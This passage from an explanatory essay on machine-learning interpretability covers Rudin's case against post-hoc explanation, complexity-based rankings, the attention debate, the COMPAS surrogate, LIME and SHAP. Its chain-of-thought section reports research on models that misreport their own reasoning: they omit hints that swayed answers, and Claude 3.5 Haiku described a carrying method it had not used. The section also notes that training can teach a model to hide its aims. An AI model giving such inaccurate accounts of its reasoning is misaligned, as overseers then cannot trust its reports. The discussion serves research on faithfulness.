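The penalty depends on the subject, and Rudin held that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist. Sparsity suits a table of medical facts, but few people would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. For photographs, Rudin and her colleagues preferred networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images and show the comparison. They advised developers to build several models and let experts in the subject choose among them, since the experts' reasons help to refine the measure of interpretability. They considered this variety normal, because researchers also choose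 among many measures of accuracy to suit the problem.

With this definition, anyone can check whether a model meets a stated constraint without having to test people. But meeting a constraint does not guarantee that people can understand the model. Rudin described a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as models whose prediction must rise with one feature. A network with a million weights could meet that constraint, yet nobody could simulate it. Even according to the 2021 survey, a solution to the formula would not necessarily be interpretable enough to use. The survey also distinguished fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and often treated the former as preferable. In Lipton's terms, that is largely a preference for simulatability.

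The definition also supports Rudin's advice to build an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box, since it gives developers something to build.

### How much does a short model help?

Sparsity is the easiest of these constraints to measure, so researchers often use it as a proxy for interpretability as a whole. Rudin justified sparsity with the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Doctors can also memorize short models, and people make fewer typing errors entering five facts than 130.

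However, Rudin and her colleagues warned that a sparser model is not always more interpretable. A lender might do better to feed the results of several small models, such as one for length of credit history and another for past defaults, into a larger model. The combination has more terms than a single short list, but a loan officer would recognize how it is organized.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tested whether people find shorter if-then rules more plausible than longer ones. The researchers used learning algorithms to generate pairs of rules, typically one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. Across five experiments, 390 workers on a crowdsourcing site made nearly 3,000 judgments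 about which rule in a pair was more plausible. The researchers found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects people leaned towards longer ones.

This result counts against using brevity to measure how convincing a model is. It has less bearing on simulatability, because the participants never had to apply a rule to a case. Fürnkranz and colleagues defined the two ideas separately. They called one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, which an experiment can measure, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They used a third term, justifiability, for agreement with what the user already knows. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but nothing people know about weather supports it. The pneumonia card is also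 comprehensible, but its asthma line is hard to justify.

### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

Some computer scientists have tried to compare types of model without involving people. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's predictions. If a question is easier to answer for one class of models than for another, they count the first class as more interpretable with respect to that question. To simplify the problem, they considered only models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

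Suppose the hospital admits every patient who scores 3 or more on the pneumonia card. The 72-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma scores 4 and gets a bed. Barceló and colleagues' main questions would then be as follows:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? It is one fact, because without the 3 points for age the score would be 1.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are? This is called a minimum sufficient reason. Here it is age and low blood pressure, which give 5 points, or 4 if the patient has asthma. Age alone isn't enough, because a patient of 72 with asthma and normal blood pressure scores 2.
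- If only some facts are known, how many of the possible patients would be admitted? Of the four possible patients aged 65 or over, three would be.

A person can check every case when there are three facts, but 1,000 facts allow 2^1000 possible patients, so even a computer needs a shortcut. For linear models, a computer can answer the first two questions by ranking the facts by how strongly each supports the decision and working down from the strongest. For neural networks, no method can answer those questions quickly in every case unless P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most theorists doubt that P = NP. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and the names in brackets are the formal classes of difficulty.

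| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Counting possible patients | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

These results mostly agree with the belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't settle which of the two simpler types is better, because each does better on one question. Counting is fast for linear models with small whole-number weights, like the card, so some of the difficulty disappears for them. Barceló and colleagues also showed that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given an unproven assumption about complexity classes and a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

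The ranking changes when the question is about the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that determines the decision for every possible input. For linear models this is harder than finding a sufficient reason for one prediction, and for trees and neural networks it is easier. The pneumonia card suggests why the task is hard for linear models. Asthma changes the decision only for patients aged 65 or over with normal blood pressure, whose score falls from 3 to 2. To find out whether a small weight among 1,000 ever matters, a computer has to search for a combination of the others that brings the total close to the cutoff.

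Later work has compared more types of model, but some of the results are a poor guide to what people find easy. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan, Amir and colleagues studied ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Combining just two linear models makes some of the questions hard for an algorithm to answer, whereas most of them can still be answered quickly for a small, fixed number of decision trees. They therefore advised developers who care about interpretability to use fewer, deeper trees rather than many shallow ones. Deeper trees can be harder for a person to read, though, because each extra level can double the number of tests in the tree.

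*Additive Models Explained* (2025), by Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, covers generalized additive models, the family that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, but without the pairs of features. If each feature can take only a few values, a computer can find the smallest change quickly. If a feature can take any value in a range and its graph comes from a neural network or a set of boosted trees, finding the smallest change is hard, because the computer has to find the highest and lowest points of each graph. A doctor with the graph on paper would find those points by eye, and would go wrong only if the curve had a spike too narrow to see.

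*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) further weakens the link between fast answers and interpretable models. It relaxes the idea of a sufficient reason so that the chosen features only have to preserve the prediction with, say, 90% probability. Finding such a set with no unnecessary features is hard for a single prediction, even with a decision tree. But when the probability is averaged over a fixed dataset to explain the whole model, the search is fast for any model that itself runs quickly, including a neural network. The algorithm starts with all the features and removes them one at a time until any further removal would take the probability below 90%. It returns a list of features that matter but doesn't show how the network uses them.

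Barceló and colleagues noted that their ranking depends on the questions they chose and on worst-case difficulty, and that most definitions of interpretability refer to people. They did not claim to have found the right definition. A later paper on the same kind of problem, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), examines when hard questions become manageable, such as when the explanation is short or the model is small in certain respects. Engineers can also often use general-purpose logic solvers to explain particular ensembles of trees.

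Even with this refinement, the analysis would not measure what people can understand. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they don't apply to one model of fixed size, such as the 11-parameter network. A question that a computer answers quickly may also take far too much work for a person, since a program can search a million-leaf tree in moments. The rankings also ignore what the features mean. If the hospital replaced "age", "low blood pressure" and "asthma" on the card with code numbers, a computer could answer all the questions just as quickly, but a doctor could no longer see that the minus sign was next to asthma.

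## Does a post-hoc explanation tell us how the model works?

Lipton divided interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanations. With post-hoc explanations, people can learn other things from a model, even when the explanations don't show precisely how it reaches its predictions. Later critics argued that many of them shouldn't be called explanations.

### Text, pictures, local accounts and examples

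Lipton described four common kinds of post-hoc explanation:

- Text: in one system, a model learned which actions to take in a game, and a second model learned to put the first one's strategy into words. The second model trained on explanations from human players, so its sentences could sound right without matching what the first model did.
- Visualisation: researchers altered a photograph to increase the activity of chosen units inside an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the classifier had trained on so many photographs of animals.
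- Local explanation: saliency maps and LIME describe how a model behaves near one input. Lipton cautioned that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.
- Example: software can find the training cases that a network represents most similarly to the current one, such as earlier tumours that resemble the one it has just called malignant.

Lipton saw two advantages in post-hoc explanation. Developers can keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. People also explain themselves this way, since the process that leads to a person's decision may be distinct from the one that produces the explanation.

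Lipton's main warning, also drawn from the comparison with people, was that developers who adjust explanations until users are satisfied could, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading accounts. Journalists and social scientists had shown that crediting college admission decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton therefore wanted anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state what it is for and show that it serves that purpose.

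He added that transparency and post-hoc explanation are not entirely separate, since some post-hoc methods are meant to show what particular parameters do. The dog faces, for example, show something about the units the researchers chose.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin made the best-known case against explaining black boxes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation, as most researchers use the word, is a second model that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.
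2. If it reproduced the black box completely, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
3. So any explanation that people need alongside the black box must differ from it somewhere.
4. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.
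5. Even an explanation that agrees almost everywhere may use completely different features, in which case it is not faithful to what the black box computes.

Rudin concluded that for high-stakes decisions developers should build an interpretable model, which supplies its own explanation.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can run both models can compare their predictions for the patient in question and discard the explanation if the predictions differ. The 10% therefore need not cast doubt on the rest. But matching predictions don't show that the two models reached them in the same way, so the argument depends mostly on the fifth step.

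### The race term in the COMPAS surrogate

Rudin's example for the fifth step is COMPAS, the secret risk tool that American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS with a linear model that included age, criminal history and race. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the secret formula behind COMPAS. They found that its scores do not seem to depend linearly on age, although its creator had said they did. Once they subtracted a curved age component from the scores, the remainder did not necessarily depend on race.

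For an invented example of this error, suppose a black box uses only age, and its scores fall steeply among young people and then level off. A researcher who knows three people's scores fits a linear surrogate to them: 11 − 0.2 × age, plus 3 points for anyone in group A.

| Person | Black box score | Surrogate score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, aged 20 | 10 | 11 − 4 + 3 = 10 |
| Group B, aged 40 | 3 | 11 − 8 = 3 |
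| Group A, aged 60 | 2 | 11 − 12 + 3 = 2 |

The surrogate matches every score, but its 3 points for group A don't correspond to anything in the black box. A straight line can't follow the curve, so the group term makes up the difference. The researcher could discover the mistake by testing the black box on a 40-year-old from group A, but the owner of a secret model may refuse access.

Rudin and colleagues reported that a simple model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. They did not prove that COMPAS ignores race or show that it is fair. Whether a formula's results differ by race is a separate question from whether it uses race, and a surrogate is poor evidence on whether it uses race.

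Rudin proposed calling methods that show how predictions relate to features "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's result would then be that a linear model with a race term fits COMPAS scores, which could be true even if the COMPAS formula has no race term. Researchers would lose nothing by changing the terms, and the change would stop a judge from reading "because they are black" as a description of how COMPAS calculates scores. The new terms are best suited to surrogate models like ProPublica's.

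### Partial explanations that are exactly right

The second step of Rudin's argument conflates equal predictions with equal calculations. If the hospital admits everyone who scores 3 or more on the pneumonia card, the card and the hospital's 11-parameter network make the same decision for all eight possible patients, but they calculate it differently. The card then describes the network's decisions perfectly, and Rudin is right that the hospital could discard the network.

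The card would still be a bad guide to how the network works. For a patient aged 65 or over with normal blood pressure, asthma takes 1 point off the card's score and 7 points off the network's. If the hospital lowered the cutoff to 2, it would admit two more kinds of patient using the card but no one new using the network.

The third step assumes that an explanation is meant to reproduce the whole model, but many useful statements about a model are not. Like the card, the network always gives a bed to patients who are 65 or over and have low blood pressure, with or without asthma. That statement leaves out the weights and the hidden units, but it is exactly true. It is also exactly true that, for patients aged 65 or over without asthma, the network's score is 5, plus 4 if they have low blood pressure, although this covers only two of the eight possible patients. Leaving something out makes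 an explanation wrong only if people take it to be complete.

Rudin gives a similar example in an appendix. A bank's model might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A client who meets that condition will be refused regardless of the rest of her credit history, so the bank can show her that condition alone as a defining reason. This model is interpretable, and the bank reads the reason directly from it, but the example shows that a short explanation of a very long model can be exact.

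A neural network's predictions have exact reasons too, since the complete list of a patient's facts always guarantees the prediction. But finding a short reason is hard, and Barceló and colleagues' results suggest that for large networks it can take impossibly long. Developers therefore turn to quick approximations such as LIME. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong for all explanations, but it mostly holds as a warning about the ones that developers can usually compute for large black boxes.

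Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, accepted Rudin's point but objected to treating explanations and interpretable models as substitutes. Reading a model doesn't reveal, for example, which training cases influenced it most or how to trick it. Post-hoc methods can supply some of this information for interpretable models too, and people can check those explanations against the model's calculation, which they cannot do with a black box.

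### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019, natural language processing researchers had a dispute over the same issues. Many of their models used attention, a component that gives each word in a text a weight and takes the weighted average of the words' internal representations. Papers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and presented the highlighted words as the reason for the model's prediction.

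Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on sentiment and topic classification, medical records, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights faithfully explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

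For the first test, they ranked words by how much the prediction responded to small changes in each word, and separately by how much it changed when they deleted the word. They then compared each ranking with the ranking by attention, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement with the first ranking was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for one set of sports posts.

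For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put most weight on the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many texts. Diabetes was an exception, because when a patient's record contained a few telling words, moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

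They suspected that the type of network was the cause. A recurrent network reads a text in sequence, so its representation of "waste" may also contain information about the surrounding words. A high weight on that representation is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself. In simpler models that treated each word separately, attention agreed much better with the other measures, at about 0.65 for film reviews.

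Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second, in which Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network that computed them and searched for alternatives one text at a time. A film review averages 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same result. That doesn't show that any trained network would produce those weights. In their view, attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

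Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several other tests. In one, they forced the network to weight all words equally. This barely changed accuracy on two news datasets, so they concluded that those datasets could not settle the question, because the models didn't need attention there. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising.

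Next, they trained a whole network to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They found such networks, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Finally, they gave different sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. The simple model should perform better if the weights contain real information about which words matter. The table gives its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

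| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three datasets, and weights chosen to differ from them usually did much worse. On the anaemia dataset the two sets did equally well, so the alternative weights are a credible competing explanation there.

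The experiments are largely compatible, because the two teams expected different things of an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know why the model made a particular prediction, and thought a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them. They acknowledged that others might accept one sufficient account. Wiegreffe and Pinter did accept one, provided the weights carry real information about the words. Their results show that attention is not arbitrary, but not that a reader can point to "waste" and say it caused the prediction.

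*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observed that the main papers implied a narrow definition, in which an explanation identifies the input words most important to a prediction. Researchers had already designed other methods for this purpose, so it argued that there was little reason to prefer attention. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, used a different standard: whether attention maps increase people's trust in and reliance on a model. They concluded from human studies that the maps do not, even for tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance.

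The debate remains unresolved, and the 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* described it as unlikely to be settled soon. The 2019 experiments focused on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, while today's large language models have many, so neither side's results carry over directly.

### Explaining the model or the world

The attention dispute was about faithfulness to the model. Watson (2022) notes in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that people who ask for a faithful explanation may want it to be faithful to something other than the model.

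In Watson's example, a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack's doctor lowers the heart rate in his record, leaves everything else unchanged, and finds that the diagnosis disappears. The model's diagnosis therefore depended on heart rate. But Jack may want to know what is happening in his body, where heart rate might only be a sign of some unmeasured process, in which case slowing his heart would not cure him.

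Questions about the model are much easier to answer than questions about the world. If a model is fixed, contains no randomness and is open to queries, anyone can change an input and see what happens, but we can't rerun Jack's life with a different heart rate. The asthma line has the same ambiguity, since it describes the card correctly but is wrong about pneumonia.

Watson used this distinction to clarify a technical argument over how to measure a feature's importance. Suppose the card gave its 3 points to patients who draw a pension instead of to those aged 65 or over. A marginal measure is calculated by changing the pension entry without regard to the other features, and it would be high here because the model uses that entry. A conditional measure is based on how much information the pension adds about deaths once age is known, so it would be zero.

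Supporters of the marginal and conditional measures had criticised each other's choice, but Watson argued that the two groups were answering different questions. A regulator who suspects that a model uses race needs the marginal measure, while a scientist who hopes to learn about a disease needs the conditional one. The original versions of LIME and SHAP vary features as if they were independent, so they belong with the marginal measures. They may therefore run the model on impossible cases, such as pregnant men, and its outputs for those cases may be of little use to a scientist.

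### Reasons that moved a decision and reasons that justify it

Someone who receives an unwelcome decision may want more than an accurate description of the model. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) borrows a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly distinguishes causal explanations from justifying ones.

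They illustrate it with John, who donates blood to get a free test for a contagious disease. That reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

Babic and colleagues argue that an effective explanation has to give motivating reasons, and that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to do this but don't. Suppose an algorithm places Tom low in the queue for a kidney. The weights LIME would report did not determine his position, because they belong to a different model. They aren't a good reason for his position either, because nobody chose them on moral grounds.

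Their criticism is convincing against surrogates, but their examples don't fully support the conclusion that post-hoc explanation is "doomed to fail". If Tom's hospital could prove that his age and test results guaranteed his position regardless of his other details, it would be telling him something true about what settled the decision, though it would still need to explain to him why those facts should count.

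Babic and colleagues would have institutions justify their decisions rather than offer better explanations of black boxes. A reviewer would assess those reasons as an appeal court assesses a judge's opinion, without asking what really moved the judge. This doesn't solve the problem in Lipton's admissions example, where a college can give respectable reasons for rejecting a candidate it actually rejected because of race. Babic and colleagues would also look at the overall pattern of decisions, which may expose widespread discrimination but could easily miss a single case.

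### When a language model states its reasons

Large language models can write out reasons in ordinary language, often before answering, in a passage called a chain of thought. Such a passage doesn't fit neatly into either half of Lipton's division. The model's earlier words become input for its later ones, so the passage can be part of the calculation. It can also be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

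Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else.
- The reasoning includes every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
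- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject.

The last condition, soundness, is doubtful because a model that reasons badly could report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues admit this and say soundness is not strictly required, but they still include it among the conditions they consider jointly necessary.

Much of their evidence concerns the other three. In one experiment they cite, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often followed this pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models also correct mistakes without mentioning them. A model might calculate the longest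 side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

Another example comes closer to a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

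All these models are from 2025 or earlier, but Barez and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because a model performs many calculations in parallel and a chain of thought presents one sequence of steps. They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and in 21.7% of them a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought matching the model's actual reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

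Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of the argument. They argue that tests with hidden hints wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. They gave three small models questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Under the usual test, at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint.

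They then replaced the whole chain of thought in those unfaithful cases with three dots. The answer changed in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model and hint, so the text had some influence on the answer. They also let the models try each of these questions many times. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

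Their most informative test separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. They removed the hint from the question but kept the chain of thought that the model had written with the hint present. With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more likely than it was with the original reasoning, written without the hint, for all three models on every task. So even a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint passed on some of its influence.

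This is good evidence that the text helped to cause the answer, but weaker evidence that the text explains it. A reader would see a series of arguments for answer C and have no way of knowing that the model wrote them because a professor supposedly favoured C. Zaman and Srivastava's results can reassure someone who wants to know whether the written steps mattered, but not someone who wants to know what swayed the model. A mention of the hint in one of 16 attempts doesn't help a person who reads only one attempt. The software that judged whether a passage mentioned the hint was unreliable, although the dots test gave the same overall result on a stricter set of cases.

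The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and Barez and colleagues don't require one to describe every calculation. Both recommend checking the text with other methods. Those checks will probably have to be specific to each kind of task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that how much a model's stated reasoning influences its answer varies substantially by task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that attempts to establish which chains of thought are faithful are also still tied to particular tasks.

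Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect more of a language model's explanations than of a person's, even though people also invent reasons after the fact. Society rarely has to take an expert's account on trust, they write, because others can compare it with documents and check the expert's licence. They also point out that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers are allowed to examine a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a person.

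## What separates a local explanation from a global one?

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the usual definitions. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a lender rejected one application. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form. They suggested that people may need local interpretability to justify a decision, and global interpretability for scientific understanding or for detecting bias. By these definitions, a chain of thought is a local explanation because it comes with one answer, and a surrogate tree that imitates a black box on every case is a global one.

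Doshi-Velez and Kim offered this as a hypothesis about which tasks call for similar explanations. Later writers have mostly used the distinction to sort methods. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes local versus global scope as a common way to classify post-hoc methods, but also lists "global pattern" as one kind of question an explanation can answer.

### About one decision, or near one input

"Local" has at least two senses. A local explanation can be about one decision, or it can describe how the model behaves near one input. An explanation of one decision can also refer to inputs far from the one being explained. For example, to explain why a borrower's score is low, a lender may compare her with the average borrower, who might be very different from her.

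LIME is local in the sense of nearness. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the explanation g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model, x is the case to explain, and g is a simple model, such as a linear one with few terms. L is the error of g on altered versions of x. For each altered case z, LIME squares the difference between the predictions of f and g and multiplies the result by a weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x to z. A small σ gives distant cases almost no weight. Ω penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limited explanations to K words by making Ω infinite for any longer one. They acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to x.

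SHAP is local in the sense that it is about one decision. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in the set S. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

The last bracket is the change in the expected prediction when someone learns feature i after learning those in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average of that change over all orderings.

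Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only formula that gives each feature one number and meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. The proof applies only after v has been chosen, and SHAP's v is an average over the whole dataset, including cases far from x.

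### A product of two inputs

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The prediction is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the average prediction is 1/4.

At (1, 1), learning x1 raises the expected prediction from 1/4 to 1/2 if x2 is unknown, and from 1/2 to 1 if x2 is already known to be 1. The average of these increases, 1/4 and 1/2, is 3/8, and x2 gets the same by symmetry.

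At (1, 0), learning x1 first again adds 1/4, but learning it second adds nothing because x2 = 0 already makes the prediction 0. The Shapley value of x1 is the average, 1/8. Learning x2 subtracts 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its value is −3/8.

The gradient is the slope of the function at one point, and many saliency maps are based on it. Calculating it requires treating the product of x1 and x2 as defined for values between 0 and 1 as well. The slope for x1 is then the value of x2, and the slope for x2 is the value of x1.

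| Input (x1, x2) | Prediction | Shapley values for x1 and x2 | Gradient for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/8 and −3/8 | 0 and 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −3/8 and 1/8 | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/8 and −1/8 | 0 and 0 |

At (1, 0), x2 has a Shapley value of −3/8 and a gradient of 1, and both are correct. The Shapley value means that learning x2 = 0 pulled the prediction below average, while the gradient means that raising x2 would raise the prediction. Someone who wants to know why the prediction is low needs the Shapley values, but they need the gradient if they want to change it. At (0, 0), the gradient is zero for both inputs, so it doesn't explain why the prediction is below average. The Shapley values there are equal and negative, but they don't show that changing one input alone would leave the prediction the same.

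### How near is near?

LIME's weights for the same model depend on σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME explains the output at (1, 0) by fitting a linear model to all four inputs. If the inputs count equally, x1 and x2 each get a weight of 1/2. With a smaller σ, inputs that differ more from (1, 0) count less. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) count a third as much as (1, 0), and (0, 1) counts a ninth as much, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4. As σ shrinks further, they approach 0 and 1, the gradient at (1, 0).

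All these answers are correct for their neighbourhoods, but a user who sees only the weights can't tell which neighbourhood produced them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five choices that can determine an attribution, including the neighbourhood, the reference case and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that researchers should report these choices along with the result.

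Shapley values depend on the data. If x2 were 1 in nine cases out of ten, the values at (1, 1) would be 0.475 for x1 and 0.075 for x2 instead of 3/8 each, although the model, the input and the gradient would be the same. *VARSHAP* (2025) criticizes SHAP for this dependence, because averages over the whole population can mislead an analyst studying patients whom some factor affects differently.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives a more troubling example. Its model has six independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model returns x1 + x2 if x6 is zero or less, and x3 + x4 otherwise. When x6 is −0.5 and x3 is 1, the model doesn't use x3, but the Shapley value of x3 is 1/4. This is because x3 comes before x6 in half of all orders, and at that point there is still an even chance that the model will use x3.

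Amoukou and Brunel consider this a failure even under ideal conditions. They tested how often each method's top-ranked features were the ones in the formula the model actually used, leaving x6 out of the scoring. SHAP got 41% right and LIME 53%, compared with 50% for a global method that gives every case the same ranking.

This test assumes that "local" means near the input. The 1/4 is defensible if the question is why the prediction differs from the average, since SHAP subtracts the same 1/4 from the contribution of x6. But few readers of a bar chart would know to combine the two bars, and many would conclude that changing x3 would change the prediction.

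### What gets lost in the average

Neither the gradients nor the Shapley values in the table give one global importance for x1, because x1 decides the outcome when x2 is 1 and does nothing when x2 is 0. People who want a single number have to average somehow:

- The average of the four Shapley values for x1 is 0, because the positive and negative ones cancel. With independent features, this happens for every model.
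- The average of their sizes, ignoring the signs, is 1/4.
- The average gradient is 1/2.

A model that returns the average of the two inputs, (x1 + x2)/2, gives the same three numbers. But in the averaging model, x1 has the same effect whatever x2 is, and the prediction at (1, 0) is 1/2 instead of 0. A reader who has only the global numbers can't tell the two models apart.

SHAP values are usually summarized globally by averaging their size for each feature across all predictions. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, pointed out that this average conflates how large an effect is with how common it is. A feature that shifts every patient's risk by 0.1 points and one that shifts the risk of one patient in a hundred by 10 points both have an average size of 0.1, but a doctor would want to know about the rare, large effect.

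"From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees" recommends keeping the explanation values for each individual prediction and plotting them together. In a model of mortality trained on 14,407 people, a plot with one dot per person showed that some medical tests with low average importance strongly affected the predictions for a few people. Another plot showed that a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

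Individual values can also expose faults that an overall figure hides. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms in data for a model that predicts how long procedures take. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of one room label's contribution to the error showed when the swap began. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) reports that researchers still commonly present global SHAP results as a ranking by size, without direction or uncertainty.

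*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured part of what is lost by averaging attributions in language models. It applied SHAP to features that a separate tool had extracted from a model's internal activity. It then compared attributions for each of 100 sentences with attributions averaged over many sentences, and tested both by switching features off. The sentence-level attributions seemed better at identifying important features, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence. They were still better at predicting the direction of a feature's effect. So in this experiment, averaging lost the direction of effects but did little harm to the ranking of active features.

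### When does a zero average mean that a feature doesn't matter?

Scientists often use the average size of a feature's SHAP values to decide whether to discard it. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even when the average is exactly zero. In its example, a model has two features and all the data lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, yet the model's output clearly depends on that feature.

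This can happen because SHAP usually varies features as if they were independent, which produces combinations that lie off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points so that the contributions cancelled out.

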